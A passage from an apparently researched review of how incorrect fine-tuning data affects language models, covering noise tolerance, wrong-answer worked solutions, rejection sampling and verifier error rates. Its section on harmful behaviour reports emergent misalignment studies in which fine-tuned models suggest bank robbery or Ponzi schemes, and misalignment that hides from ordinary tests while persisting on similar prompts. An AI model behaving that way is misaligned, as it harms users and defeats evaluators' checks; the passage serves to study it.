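The same problem affects *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, in which Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers about coding, finance, health or law. Between 10% and 90% of the answers in each set were correct. The wrong ones were either obviously wrong, such as telling a future parent to put everything into high-risk stocks, or subtly wrong, such as describing municipal bonds as risk-free. A language model then graded each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions in the same subject, on a scale from "excellent" to "dangerous".

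The next table shows how many of about 100 answers the grader rated "poor" or "dangerous" after training with obviously wrong answers.

| Wrong answers in training | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

According to the paper's abstract, performance in a subject "dramatically" degrades when 10% to 25% of the data is incorrect, but in the results section the effect of the same amounts is described as insignificant. The counts of bad answers support the results section. The large loss at 10% is in "excellent" ratings, which fell from 89 to 16 in finance, from 92 to 42 in health and from 78 to 9 in law. Nearly all the answers that lost that rating were rated "good" instead.

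Wrong training answers probably didn't cause most of that fall. When the share of wrong answers rose from 10% to 25%, the "excellent" counts barely changed, to 14, 44 and 5. Fine-tuning may have changed the style or level of detail of the answers whether or not the data was correct. Testing a model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct answers would have shown whether it did, but the point marked "100% correct" in the paper's graphs is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The study is therefore good evidence of serious damage when half or more of the advice is wrong, but weak evidence about the effect of 10% wrong answers.

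### Harmful behaviour on other subjects

Ouyang and colleagues also tested for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area behaves harmfully in others. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on ordinary bad advice can also cause emergent misalignment. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it with 44 prompts meant to bring out harmful behaviour. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked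 for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things. Training on the correct answers had no such effect.

The effect also appears in OLMo 3 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo gave acceptable answers to such questions more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time.

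Estimates vary of how much bad data it takes to misalign a model. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed right and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but code had to be 75% insecure. Ouyang and colleagues found that when 90% of the training answers were subtly wrong, 39% of the finance model's replies and 47% of the law model's were misaligned. They found no misalignment when half or fewer of the answers were wrong, and none at any level for coding. Their paper gives identical misalignment figures for health and finance, apparently by mistake, so we can't compare its health results with Wang and colleagues' 25%.

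The theory of label noise doesn't obviously predict any of this. It describes how wrong labels change a model's answers to the same question or similar ones, and a question about brakes has little in common with one about making money. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in GPT-4o's internal activity and found a pattern, which they call a "toxic persona", that became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening the pattern in the original model made it misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. On this account, thousands of bad answers, unlike scattered mistakes, are evidence about the kind of character who would write them, and becoming more like that character efficiently raises the probability of all those answers.

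Harmless wrong answers can have the same effect as harmful advice. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had models write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. For a problem whose answer is 108, a slightly wrong solution gave 110 and a very wrong one gave 240. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on the worst, more than 60% were. Every answer in both training sets was wrong, so the noise rate can't explain the difference.

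Misalignment was closely related to how low a probability the model gave the wrong answers before training. After training, the model wrote wrong answers like those in its training data, but it still gave the right options a higher probability on multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that this conflict causes the misalignment. They tested this by training the model on false versions of 12 facts from the news in two ways. One dataset asserted the false fact, while the other came from a coherent story in which it was true. The story dataset led the model to adopt the false fact more fully, and it produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two datasets also differed in wording.

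Not all of the evidence shows that worse errors cause more misalignment. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after training on subtly wrong advice than on obviously wrong advice. Their grading may explain some of the difference, because they excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of them. Subtly wrong medical advice can also be as dangerous as obviously wrong advice, which isn't true of errors in arithmetic.

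These experiments are a poor model of a teacher's honest mistakes. Both teams told a model to answer wrongly, so the errors shared a cause, unlike ordinary mistakes. A competent teacher also tends to make errors on difficult questions, where a student is less likely to be confident in the right answer. If the explanation in *Knowingly Wrong* is correct, such errors should cause little misalignment. The danger is greater when a weak teacher trains a strong student, or when a pipeline fault attaches obviously wrong answers to easy questions.

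Standard tests may miss harmful behaviour caused by bad training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that diluting bad data with good data, or fine-tuning on good data afterwards, can remove the behaviour from ordinary tests while leaving it in place for prompts that resemble the bad data. Ouyang and colleagues measured no misalignment at 50% errors, but their models could still misbehave on such prompts. So could OpenAI's model trained on insecure code, although 120 examples of secure code removed almost all its measured misalignment. The toxic-persona pattern was already more active with 5% bad data, when tests still measured no misalignment.

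### Why the tolerable rates differ so much

**Kind of error.** Khan and Misri's comparison at 20% noise is the clearest evidence that the kind of error matters, but differences between tasks also suggest it. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, flipping 40% of the labels left Qwen2 close to guessing on reviews, but the same share of wrong translations lowered its translation score only from 44.8 to 42.7. A review has only one possible wrong label, whereas the wrong translations had little in common. Scattered errors can still do more harm than this, since the wrong answers in the study's reading test were also random and lowered Qwen2's score from 68.0 to 49.7. Llama-2 scored 79.0, 52.2 and 73.9 on that test with 20%, 30% and 40% noise. Going from 30% to 40% noise can't really have helped, so single runs like these can't establish a precise limit.

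**Dataset size.** With 20% random noise, Laya lost 5.6 points when it trained on 1,413 rows and 3.4 when it trained on 2,818. The theory predicts a larger loss on the smaller dataset, but the size of the difference is uncertain. A second clean run on 1,413 rows scored 1.1 points lower than the one used for the comparison, and training on the smaller dataset also involved half as many steps.

A pretrained model's prior knowledge partly protects it from wrong labels. Khan and Misri trained a simple classifier on the same rows using only counts of words and letter sequences. At 40% random noise, this classifier lost 19.5 points of accuracy, more than twice Laya's 8.7, although the two were almost equally accurate with clean labels.

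Fine-tuning on noisy data can do more harm to a model that already does the task well. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.2 3B scored 39.9 on judging the tone of financial news before fine-tuning and 56.2 after training with 30% wrong labels, because the right labels still taught it something about the task. Llama 3.1 8B already scored 82.7 on school science, and training with the same share of wrong labels lowered its score by 12 points.

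The gain on financial news might have been larger with clean labels instead of 30% noise. A builder can compare a fine-tuned model with the untuned one to decide whether to fine-tune at all, but needs a model fine-tuned on clean data to see how much harm the errors did. The measured loss also depends on the test. With half of the training answers wrong, Cho's LLaMA 2, trained on questions from other datasets, lost 4.8 points on MMLU, while Luo and colleagues' Llama 3.1, trained on MMLU questions, lost 17.8. LLaMA 2 lost less than one point on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, even when all of its training answers were wrong. In *Knowingly Wrong*, scores on general knowledge and following instructions mostly held up even in models that had become badly misaligned.

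## Whether a worked solution with a wrong final answer is a bad example

Rejection sampling is a common way to build a dataset of worked solutions. A teacher model writes several solutions to each problem, a program compares each final answer with a reference answer, and the builder discards the solutions that don't match. The usual argument for discarding them is that when the final answer is wrong, the reasoning is mostly wrong too, and that a student model learns whatever reasoning its training text contains. If both claims are true, removing these solutions should make the student more accurate.

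The evidence so far is mixed. Cho's models got worse as the share of wrong explanations rose, but the student models in *ResearchMath-14K* improved even though nearly all the attempts they trained on were wrong. The final answer is also only a small part of the label in a worked solution. The training solutions in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) averaged 1,337 tokens each, and the answer takes up only a handful of them, so the model trains mostly on the steps before it.

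### How much of a wrong solution is wrong

Yu and colleagues give the example of the product 8/4 · 12/8 · 16/12 ⋯ 2008/2004. Each factor simplifies to (n + 1)/n, so almost everything cancels. A correct solution takes n from 1 to 501 and gets 502, while a wrong one takes n from 2 to 502 and gets 503/2. The range of n is the only mistake in the wrong solution. The simplifying and cancelling are valid, and they are the steps that would help with another problem.

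Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, read ten wrong-answer solutions from each of two teacher models to find out how common such near misses are. Thirteen of the 20 had only minor problems, and seven were wrong throughout. They also found faulty reasoning in six of 20 solutions with right answers. The samples are too small to give reliable percentages, but they show that the final answer is a poor guide to whether the steps are correct.

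Two solutions to a counting problem illustrate this. A student must choose four of six courses, and the four must include English and at least one of the two mathematics courses. There are 9 ways to do this. The first solution divides the problem into the correct three cases, but counts six ways, instead of three, to choose two courses out of three, and gets 15. The second counts a single case three times, misses the other cases, and gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 by luck. Rejection sampling keeps the second solution and discards the first, even though only the first has the correct cases.

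Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, measured how many mistakes in its training data a model can tolerate by adding them deliberately. They wrote a program that does arithmetic and records its steps. They then fine-tuned Pythia-410m (410 million parameters) on 20,000 of these traces and tested it on 1,000 new problems.

The program can make local errors or spreading errors. For a local error, it finishes the calculation correctly and then changes random digits in the written trace, so one wrong digit doesn't affect the others. For a spreading error, it changes a number during the calculation, and the mistake carries into every later step that uses that number.

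Local errors did little harm. The model learned to add numbers of up to ten digits perfectly even when 70% of the digits in every trace were corrupt. At that rate, a five-digit sum is fully correct in only about one trace in 400, so nearly all the training solutions ended in a wrong answer. The model failed completely when 90% of the digits were corrupt, which is the theoretical limit for random noise with ten possible labels. Below that limit, the model can still infer the right digit from the question, which Havrilla and Iyer left unchanged.

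Spreading errors were much more destructive. Once each new number had more than a 50% chance of an error, the model failed at every task, including addition. When finding the median of a list, it could not learn to divide by two reliably at error rates above 30%. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can make up for a local error by relying on several earlier steps, most of which are still correct, whereas everything after a spreading error is unreliable. Part of the difference is that a single spreading error corrupts many later digits.

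Nearly every solution with a wrong answer contains a spreading error, since the mistake has to reach the last line. In the product example, the wrong range carries through to 503/2. But that solution has only one such error, and the later steps are correct for the range it uses. The traces that stopped Pythia from learning had errors in a third or more of their numbers.

Missing steps can also do harm, and checking the final answer doesn't detect them. When Havrilla and Iyer deleted about three-quarters of the lines from every addition trace, accuracy fell to 60%. When they deleted all the intermediate lines and left only the answer, accuracy was 91%. The most harmful traces therefore seem to be those that skip steps unpredictably.

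The written steps also protect the student from wrong digits. When the researchers trained the same model on answers alone, its accuracy on addition fell roughly in proportion to the share of corrupted examples and reached zero when all of them were corrupt. The student's tolerance for mistakes in worked solutions is therefore no reason to accept them in short answers or category labels.

### Solutions that are wrong from start to finish

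Chandra and colleagues went to the opposite extreme from a near miss by asking Gemma-2-27B to write completely flawed solutions to competition problems. In a problem about how many lemons are needed for a given amount of lemonade, one such solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of the number of lemons. They mixed the flawed solutions with ones from the same model that reached the right answer, then fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the mixture.

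| Training solutions | Accuracy on 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|
| All with right answers | 23% |
| All with ordinary wrong answers | 19% |
| 25% completely flawed, the rest with right answers | 18% |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% |
| 100% completely flawed | 8% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 12%, or 17% with four worked examples in its prompt, so training only on completely flawed solutions made it worse than no training. Training only on ordinary wrong solutions did about as much harm as making a quarter of the dataset completely flawed. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the test has only 500 problems and each figure is the best score at any point in training, but the steady decline is more reliable.

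Chandra and colleagues regard 25% flawed solutions as tolerable because the student still did about as well as one trained on correct human-written solutions, which scored 17%. That is a weak standard because the human solutions were much harder for the student to predict from the start, with a loss of 0.86 compared with 0.57 for the teacher's right-answer solutions. When Gemma-2-27B reworded the human solutions, the score rose to 20%. A model-written solution with a wrong answer can therefore be a better training example than a correct human one because its style is easier to learn, even if its mistakes do harm. The student trained on the 25% mixture scored five points below the 23% achieved with right-answer solutions from the same teacher.

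### What students learn from wrong solutions

The most direct test of whether students learn the mistakes is to train them on nothing else. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems. A checking program sorted the 48,000 solutions into 22,222 with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of four models on the two sets, for three passes each, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. These are the average scores after training with cross-entropy:

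| Student | Before fine-tuning | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% | 79% |

Across these runs and a second set with a different loss function, students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers and kept 94.7% of the gain from fine-tuning. Llama did noticeably worse than the others in the table, but it kept about 95% of its gain in the second set, so some of its shortfall may be due to chance.

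The result also held in other set-ups. When Gemma3-12B wrote the solutions, the students trained on wrong answers scored within 0.6 points of the others. The largest gap in these further tests was 2.1 points, for Qwen3-4B trained on much longer solutions from a teacher in "thinking" mode. On tests of general knowledge, science and programming, the four students trained on wrong answers with cross-entropy scored between 0.9 points lower and 1.6 points higher than their counterparts.

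Yu and colleagues tested the students on the problems they had been trained on. Qwen3-4B solved 13.1% of these before fine-tuning, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions to them, and 36.4% after training on right solutions. The improvement from wrong solutions seems to contradict the theory of maximum likelihood, because a student that perfectly fits the labels for a problem will never give the right answer if every label is wrong.

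The theory describes a student that has fitted its labels completely, and three passes over thousands of long solutions don't come close to that. A wrong multiplication in one solution also trains the same parameters as correct multiplications in thousands of others, which counteract it. The last step usually just repeats the result of the line before, which is a sound rule even when that result is wrong. Cho's false explanations lacked this protection because the mistake was the point of the whole text.

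Correct solutions don't seem to teach much new content either. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on many solutions to just 444 problems, all of which it already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. It improved about as much as it did after training on 3,000 random problems. Qwen3-14B gave a similar result with 643 easy problems. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning on long solutions mainly teaches a way of working, such as splitting a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through to the end.

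Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded on only 6.9% of its attempts at the benchmark problems, but it solved 50.5% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training on right solutions raised these figures to 26.5% and 57.5%, and training on wrong ones raised them to 25.9% and 56.1%. Most of the improvement thus came from succeeding more often on problems the model could already solve occasionally, and training on solutions that contain a mistake can produce that improvement almost as well as training on correct ones.

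Adding wrong solutions can help when right ones are scarce. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 20.4% on the five benchmarks after training on only 512 right solutions. When Yu and colleagues added five wrong solutions for every right one, it averaged 26.4%, about the same as with all 22,222 right solutions. Both runs made 15 passes over their data, so the model also got six times as much training with the added solutions. The benefit shrank as the number of right solutions grew.

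Two features of the experiment probably make wrong solutions look better than they are. First, the checking program, Math-Verify, may reject some right answers. Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* reports that switching from Math-Verify to a language model as judge accepted more solutions and produced better student models. If some of the 25,778 "wrong" solutions were right, the true gap between the two sets is wider than the measured one. Second, Yu and colleagues note that the teacher, Qwen3-4B, is competent, so many of its failures are near misses. They don't extend their conclusion to reasoning that has broken down completely.

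### Whether removing bad solutions helps

A builder usually has to decide whether it is worth removing a minority of bad solutions, rather than choose between all right and all wrong ones. Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) studied this in *OpenMathInstruct-2* while building a dataset of 14 million math solutions at NVIDIA. They used Llama-3.1-405B as the teacher and the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model as the student, and averaged each result over four training runs.

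They started with solutions that had the right answer and tried to remove those with bad reasoning. They used two instructions for a model acting as judge, and two scores from a reward model, which rates the quality of answers.

| Filter | Solutions left | Accuracy on 1,000 MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128,000 | 43.6 ± 1.7 |
| Judge, first instruction | 113,000 | 43.6 ± 0.1 |
| Judge, second instruction | 116,000 | 43.0 ± 0.8 |
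| Reward model, helpfulness | 118,000 | 43.8 ± 0.4 |
| Reward model, correctness | 120,000 | 43.1 ± 0.4 |

None of the filters made a meaningful difference, but they removed only 6% to 12% of the data. When the researchers read 20 of the rejected solutions, about 60% were faulty. The faulty solutions removed by even the strictest filter may therefore have made up only about 7% of the dataset, which is too little to show whether bad reasoning matters.

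Toshniwal and colleagues therefore did the reverse and added the teacher's own wrong-answer solutions. They tested datasets of different sizes in which these made up 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the solutions. With 256,000 solutions or more, the student lost little or no accuracy when up to 20% were wrong.

These solutions covered only about 6,500 problems, so a dataset of 256,000 averages 39 solutions per problem. At 20% noise, about 31 are right and eight are wrong. Wrong solutions will be more common on hard problems, but on most problems the right answer has a large majority, and maximum likelihood should work well there despite the errors. The same share of wrong answers could do more harm in a dataset with one solution per problem.

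They also shuffled some of the correct solutions so that each was paired with an unrelated question. Every step was still valid, but the solution didn't answer the question. The student still did well when 40% of the dataset was mismatched, so these errors hurt its performance less than the teacher's real mistakes did. One likely reason is that shuffling pairs a question with many different wrong solutions, whereas a teacher tends to repeat the same one. A solution's opening lines also usually reveal which problem it solves, so the student can still learn how the later steps follow from them.

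Guha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about filtering for their OpenThoughts3 dataset, which has much longer reasoning traces. For mathematics, their comparison included two sets of 31,600 answers from the 63,200 they generated, one selected at random and the other from answers that a GPT model had verified.

| Selection of mathematics answers | Number | Mathematics benchmarks | Mathematics, code and science |
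|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 63,200 | 65.6 | 41.9 |
| Random half | 31,600 | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| Verified by GPT | 31,600 | 61.4 | 40.0 |

The verified answers were worse training data than a random selection. Each mathematics score has a standard error of about one point, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 3.4-point gap. The best filter for code was a simple classifier that preferred answers resembling DeepSeek-R1's to answers resembling a weaker model's. The best filter for science kept the longest answers. Neither filter checks whether an answer is right, and neither clearly beat training on all the answers.

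Results from an earlier dataset in the same project suggest the opposite. For OpenThoughts-114K, DeepSeek-R1 answered 173,000 questions, and about 59,000 of its answers failed verification. The developers trained one 32-billion-parameter student on only the verified answers and another on all 173,000. According to Bespoke Labs, keeping the failed answers "can harm performance", although the student trained on all the answers still did well compared with other models of its size.

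A third of the answers in that dataset failed verification, well above the 20% that did little harm in OpenMathInstruct-2. The developers also appear to have collected only one answer per question, so there were no correct answers to the same question to offset a wrong one, whereas OpenThoughts3 has up to 16 answers per question. Either difference could explain the conflict, as could the much larger student model.

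### Tasks on which right answers matter more

Chandra and colleagues compared training on right-answer and wrong-answer solutions across four tasks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), MBPP (short programming exercises) and Countdown (a number puzzle). Gemma-2-27B wrote all the solutions. Each cell gives the student's accuracy after training on wrong-answer solutions, then after training on right-answer ones.

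| Task | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40% / 38% | 59% / 58% | 69% / 70% |
| MATH | 19% / 23% | 23% / 22% | 53% / 52% |
| MBPP | 26% / 29% | 43% / 49% | 45% / 47% |
| Countdown | 16% / 36% | 21% / 38% | 18% / 34% |

On Countdown, training on right answers was about twice as effective as training on wrong ones. Before fine-tuning, none of the students could solve these puzzles without examples, and with four examples in the prompt they solved 6%, 16% and 9%. Measured from those four-example scores, wrong solutions gave 23% to 36% of the gain that right solutions did. For the students of Yu and colleagues, that share was almost 95%.

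The structure of the puzzle may explain this. A player has to reach a target by combining given numbers, using each one once. To make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86, a correct solution is (86 − 50) + 63 − 42. A wrong solution from the same teacher starts with the fact that 63 − 6 is 57, fails to make a 6, and ends with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31. All the difficulty lies in finding a combination that works, and this solution doesn't contain one. It also gives the student an example of stopping before reaching the target. The wrong solution in the product example, by contrast, still contains the whole method.

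Pretraining had also taught the student models far less about Countdown than about ordinary mathematics, which appeared often in the pretraining data. Qwen2.5-1.5B already solved 53% of the MATH problems before fine-tuning, and training on either set of solutions in the table changed that figure little. A flawed solution can still give a model practice in applying what it has already learned, but mistakes should matter more when the model must learn the subject from the training text.

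Most of the experiments that find wrong solutions harmless use mathematics, so their results may not carry over to subjects that are new to the student. Yu and colleagues partly answer this objection with an experiment on science questions. Qwen3-4B averaged 38.5% on non-mathematical benchmarks after training on wrong answers and 37.6% after training on right ones. But these benchmarks measure reading, reasoning and broad knowledge, so a student could do well on them and still have picked up particular false claims from its training data.

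Errors in training data can also affect more than accuracy. In *Knowingly Wrong*, deliberate errors caused a kind of misalignment that a benchmark of mathematics problems wouldn't reveal.

### Hard problems that filters remove

A filter that checks final answers also changes which problems the student practises on. Suppose a teacher writes 16 solutions to an easy problem and 16 to a hard one, and gets 15 right on the easy problem and two on the hard one. Filtering cuts the hard problem's share of the solutions from half to two out of 17, or 12%. If the teacher never solves the hard problem, the student never sees it. Toshniwal and colleagues correct for this when they shrink a dataset, by choosing solutions that represent all the questions as equally as possible, but they can't do this for a question the teacher never solved.

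Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hint Tuning*, blame this effect for a large loss of accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to reason more briefly, using shortened versions of its own solutions to 1,000 difficult problems. Only 421 of the solutions had right answers. Training on all 1,000 gave a score of 50.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while training on only those 421 gave 43.3%. On HMMT 2025, another competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. Keeping only the solutions with right answers had removed many long, exploratory solutions to hard problems and reduced the standard deviation of solution length from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300.

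The filtered set was less than half the size of the unfiltered one, so this comparison can't separate the effect of removing hard problems from the effect of training on less data. Training on 421 randomly selected solutions would have helped. Each competition also has only 30 problems, so the gaps amount to two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. The model had scored 73.3% on AIME before fine-tuning, so both versions of the training lowered its score there.

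The equal-sized sets in OpenThoughts3 are better evidence because they rule out size as the explanation. If verification mostly removed answers to difficult questions, the verified set would have been easier than the random one, and that could explain its lower score. Guha and colleagues had found at an earlier stage that choosing questions with long responses improved results in mathematics, so losing such questions would plausibly do harm.

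Problem difficulty may also help explain why right and wrong solutions nearly tied in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. They sorted the teacher's solutions by final answer, so the wrong set must contain a larger share of attempts at hard problems. Practice on those problems may have offset some of the harm from the mistakes. Chandra and colleagues reduced this imbalance by choosing one right and one wrong solution to the same problem where they could, and found that right answers had a clear advantage on Countdown and a smaller one on programming.

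A builder can also keep the hard problems by helping the teacher solve them. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), the teacher could solve 768 problems unaided. A student trained on those solutions alone scored 59.9% on AIME problems, no better than the baseline of 60.6%, and often failed to finish its answers. The researchers then took solutions the teacher had written with hints, removed those with obvious generation faults, and added the rest to the training data, which raised the score by more than four points. They identified the faults from records of how the teacher produced each solution, such as how many hints it needed and whether the hints led to progress.

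## Filtering and correcting the data

Filtering out solutions with wrong final answers did not improve results on several mathematics datasets, but wrong answers do more harm on other tasks. On those tasks, dataset builders have to find the wrong answers before they can delete or replace them.

### Checking against a key or a test

If the questions come with reference answers, the builder can use rejection sampling, keeping only the solutions whose final answers match. For programming tasks, the builder can run the generated code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones.

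Tests can only catch faults that their inputs expose. A median function that fails on lists of even length will pass if every test uses a list of odd length. Answer checkers tend to make the opposite mistake and reject right answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran three widely used checking programs on model answers from four mathematics datasets. Almost every answer the programs accepted was right, but they rejected between 5% and 22% of the right answers, depending on the program and the dataset. One rejected an angle of 45° because the answer key gave π/4. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the programs rejected between 42% and 65% of the right answers.

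A language model can recheck the answers that the program rejects. On the dataset with the most false rejections, adding a small model trained to do this raised the share of correct answers accepted from 88% to 98%, and 98% of the accepted answers were still correct. Neither check helps if the answer key is wrong.

### Votes, second models and round trips

Without an answer key, the builder can have the teacher answer each question several times and keep only the solutions that end in the most common answer. This removes scattered mistakes but makes repeated ones more common in the data. If the teacher gives the same wrong answer to a question 70% of the time, filtering many samples this way raises the error rate on that question from 70% to 100%.

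Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem. If the builder keeps a question only when at least 12 of 16 answers agree, the repeated mistake passes 45% of the time. On a question that the teacher gets right 60% of the time, the right answer passes only 17% of the time.

A second model can also answer the question without seeing the first model's answer, as in Khan and Misri's pipeline for support tickets. Builders keep the example if the two answers match and usually drop it if they don't, because a mismatch doesn't show which model is wrong.

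Round-trip consistency applies the same idea to generated questions. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) used three models in turn. The first picked a short answer from a passage, such as "1903" from a text about baseball's first World Series. The second took the passage and that answer and generated the question "when did the red sox first go to the world series". The third answered the question from the passage, without being given the first model's answer. The pipeline kept the question if the third model's answer was also "1903".

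This check discarded 60% to 70% of the questions but still left many errors. The researchers inspected 90 examples by hand and found that 39% of the 46 kept ones were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 discarded ones. These figures imply that the filter kept between half and two-thirds of the correct examples and roughly a quarter to a third of the wrong ones, though the samples are small. All three models started from BERT and learned from the same labelled data, so they may well have made some of the same mistakes.

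Training on filtered questions worked better than training on unfiltered ones. Together, two filtered sets raised the share of exactly right answers on a reading test from 78.7% to 81.2%. The models then trained on human-labelled questions, which probably corrected some of what they had learned from wrong answers.

Unlike a blind second model, a model judge sees the proposed solution along with the question. It usually writes out some reasoning, then gives a verdict. Judges can assess advice and other free text that has no single final answer to compare.

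### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the teacher is right 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 630 of the 700 right ones and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so 8.7% of the kept data is wrong. If the teacher is right only 20% of the time, the same verifier accepts 180 right answers and 160 wrong ones, so 47% of the kept data is wrong.

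In general, if a share r of the answers are right, and the verifier accepts a share a of the right answers and b of the wrong ones, the wrong share of the kept data is

b(1 − r) / (ar + b(1 − r))

The filter multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by a/b, which is 4.5 in this example. Hard questions start with a low ratio, so they end with a low one too. An average over the whole dataset can hide this. If half of the 1,000 answers are to easy questions (70% right) and half are to hard ones (20% right), the filtered data is 21% wrong overall, but almost half of the answers to hard questions are wrong.

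Better verification can't prevent the shift towards easy questions described in the previous section. In this example, the hard questions' share falls from 50% to 33%, and a perfect verifier would reduce it to 22%, because it would keep 350 answers to easy questions and only 100 to hard ones. The builder would then need to sample 3.5 times as many answers to the hard questions to get equal numbers of right answers for both kinds.

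### Measured error rates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compiles error rates from 58 studies of verifiers, most of them about verifiers used to provide rewards. The first four rows of the table come from this survey, and the last two are derived from the accuracy figures that Liang and colleagues report for judges working without a reference answer.

| Verifier | Material | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
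|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Original unit tests | MBPP programming tasks | 15.3% | not given |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | mathematics, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | challenging problems in *MathDebugger* | 41% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o1 | challenging problems in *MathDebugger* | 22% | 21% |

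The figure for unit tests counts programs that the original tests accept and a larger set of tests rejects. When researchers inspected such programs, only about half were wrong. Adding tests doesn't always help. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to repair a test suite were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

Model judges make enough errors to limit what filtering can achieve. In the *MathDebugger* set, 37% of the answers to challenging problems are wrong. Keeping only the answers GPT-4o accepts would reduce this share to 22%. Using o1 instead would reduce it to 14% but also discard a fifth of the right answers.

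A judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. Qwen2.5-72B, the best judge of answers to the simple problems, scored 82.4%, but a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 79.6%, the share of right answers in the set. Skill at solving problems also doesn't reliably predict skill at checking answers. On the challenging problems, the version of Qwen2.5-72B specialised in mathematics judged 71.7% of answers correctly, compared with 75.1% for the general version.

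Real judges also do worse on hard questions, which adds to the problem in the calculation above. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's answers to more than 4,000 problems without reference answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the judges rejected 0.6% of the right answers in the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% in the hardest. If the verifier in the earlier example accepted only 51% of right answers to the hard questions, and still accepted 20% of wrong ones, 61% of the kept answers to those questions would be wrong instead of 47%.

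The judges' written reasoning suggests that they rejected some right answers because of their own mistakes. They often solved the problem themselves and compared their result with the answer they were judging. Zhou and colleagues found mistakes in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems. A larger judge did little better on these problems.

Wrong answers from strong models are harder to catch than those from weak ones. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge, rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak models more often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, while strong models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it. If 30% of a teacher's answers are wrong and the judge rejects 17% of those, 26% of the kept data will be wrong even if the judge accepts every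 right answer.

After filtering, an expensive teacher model may therefore help less than expected. On problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B, but the difference was only 2.5 points among the answers that GPT-4o accepted. The stronger model still has an advantage on problems that the weaker one never solves, because filtering can't supply the missing solutions.

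### Errors that the teacher and the verifier share

A blind second model can't detect a mistake it shares with the teacher. Such mistakes are common. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both get a four-option question wrong, they choose the same option about 60% of the time.

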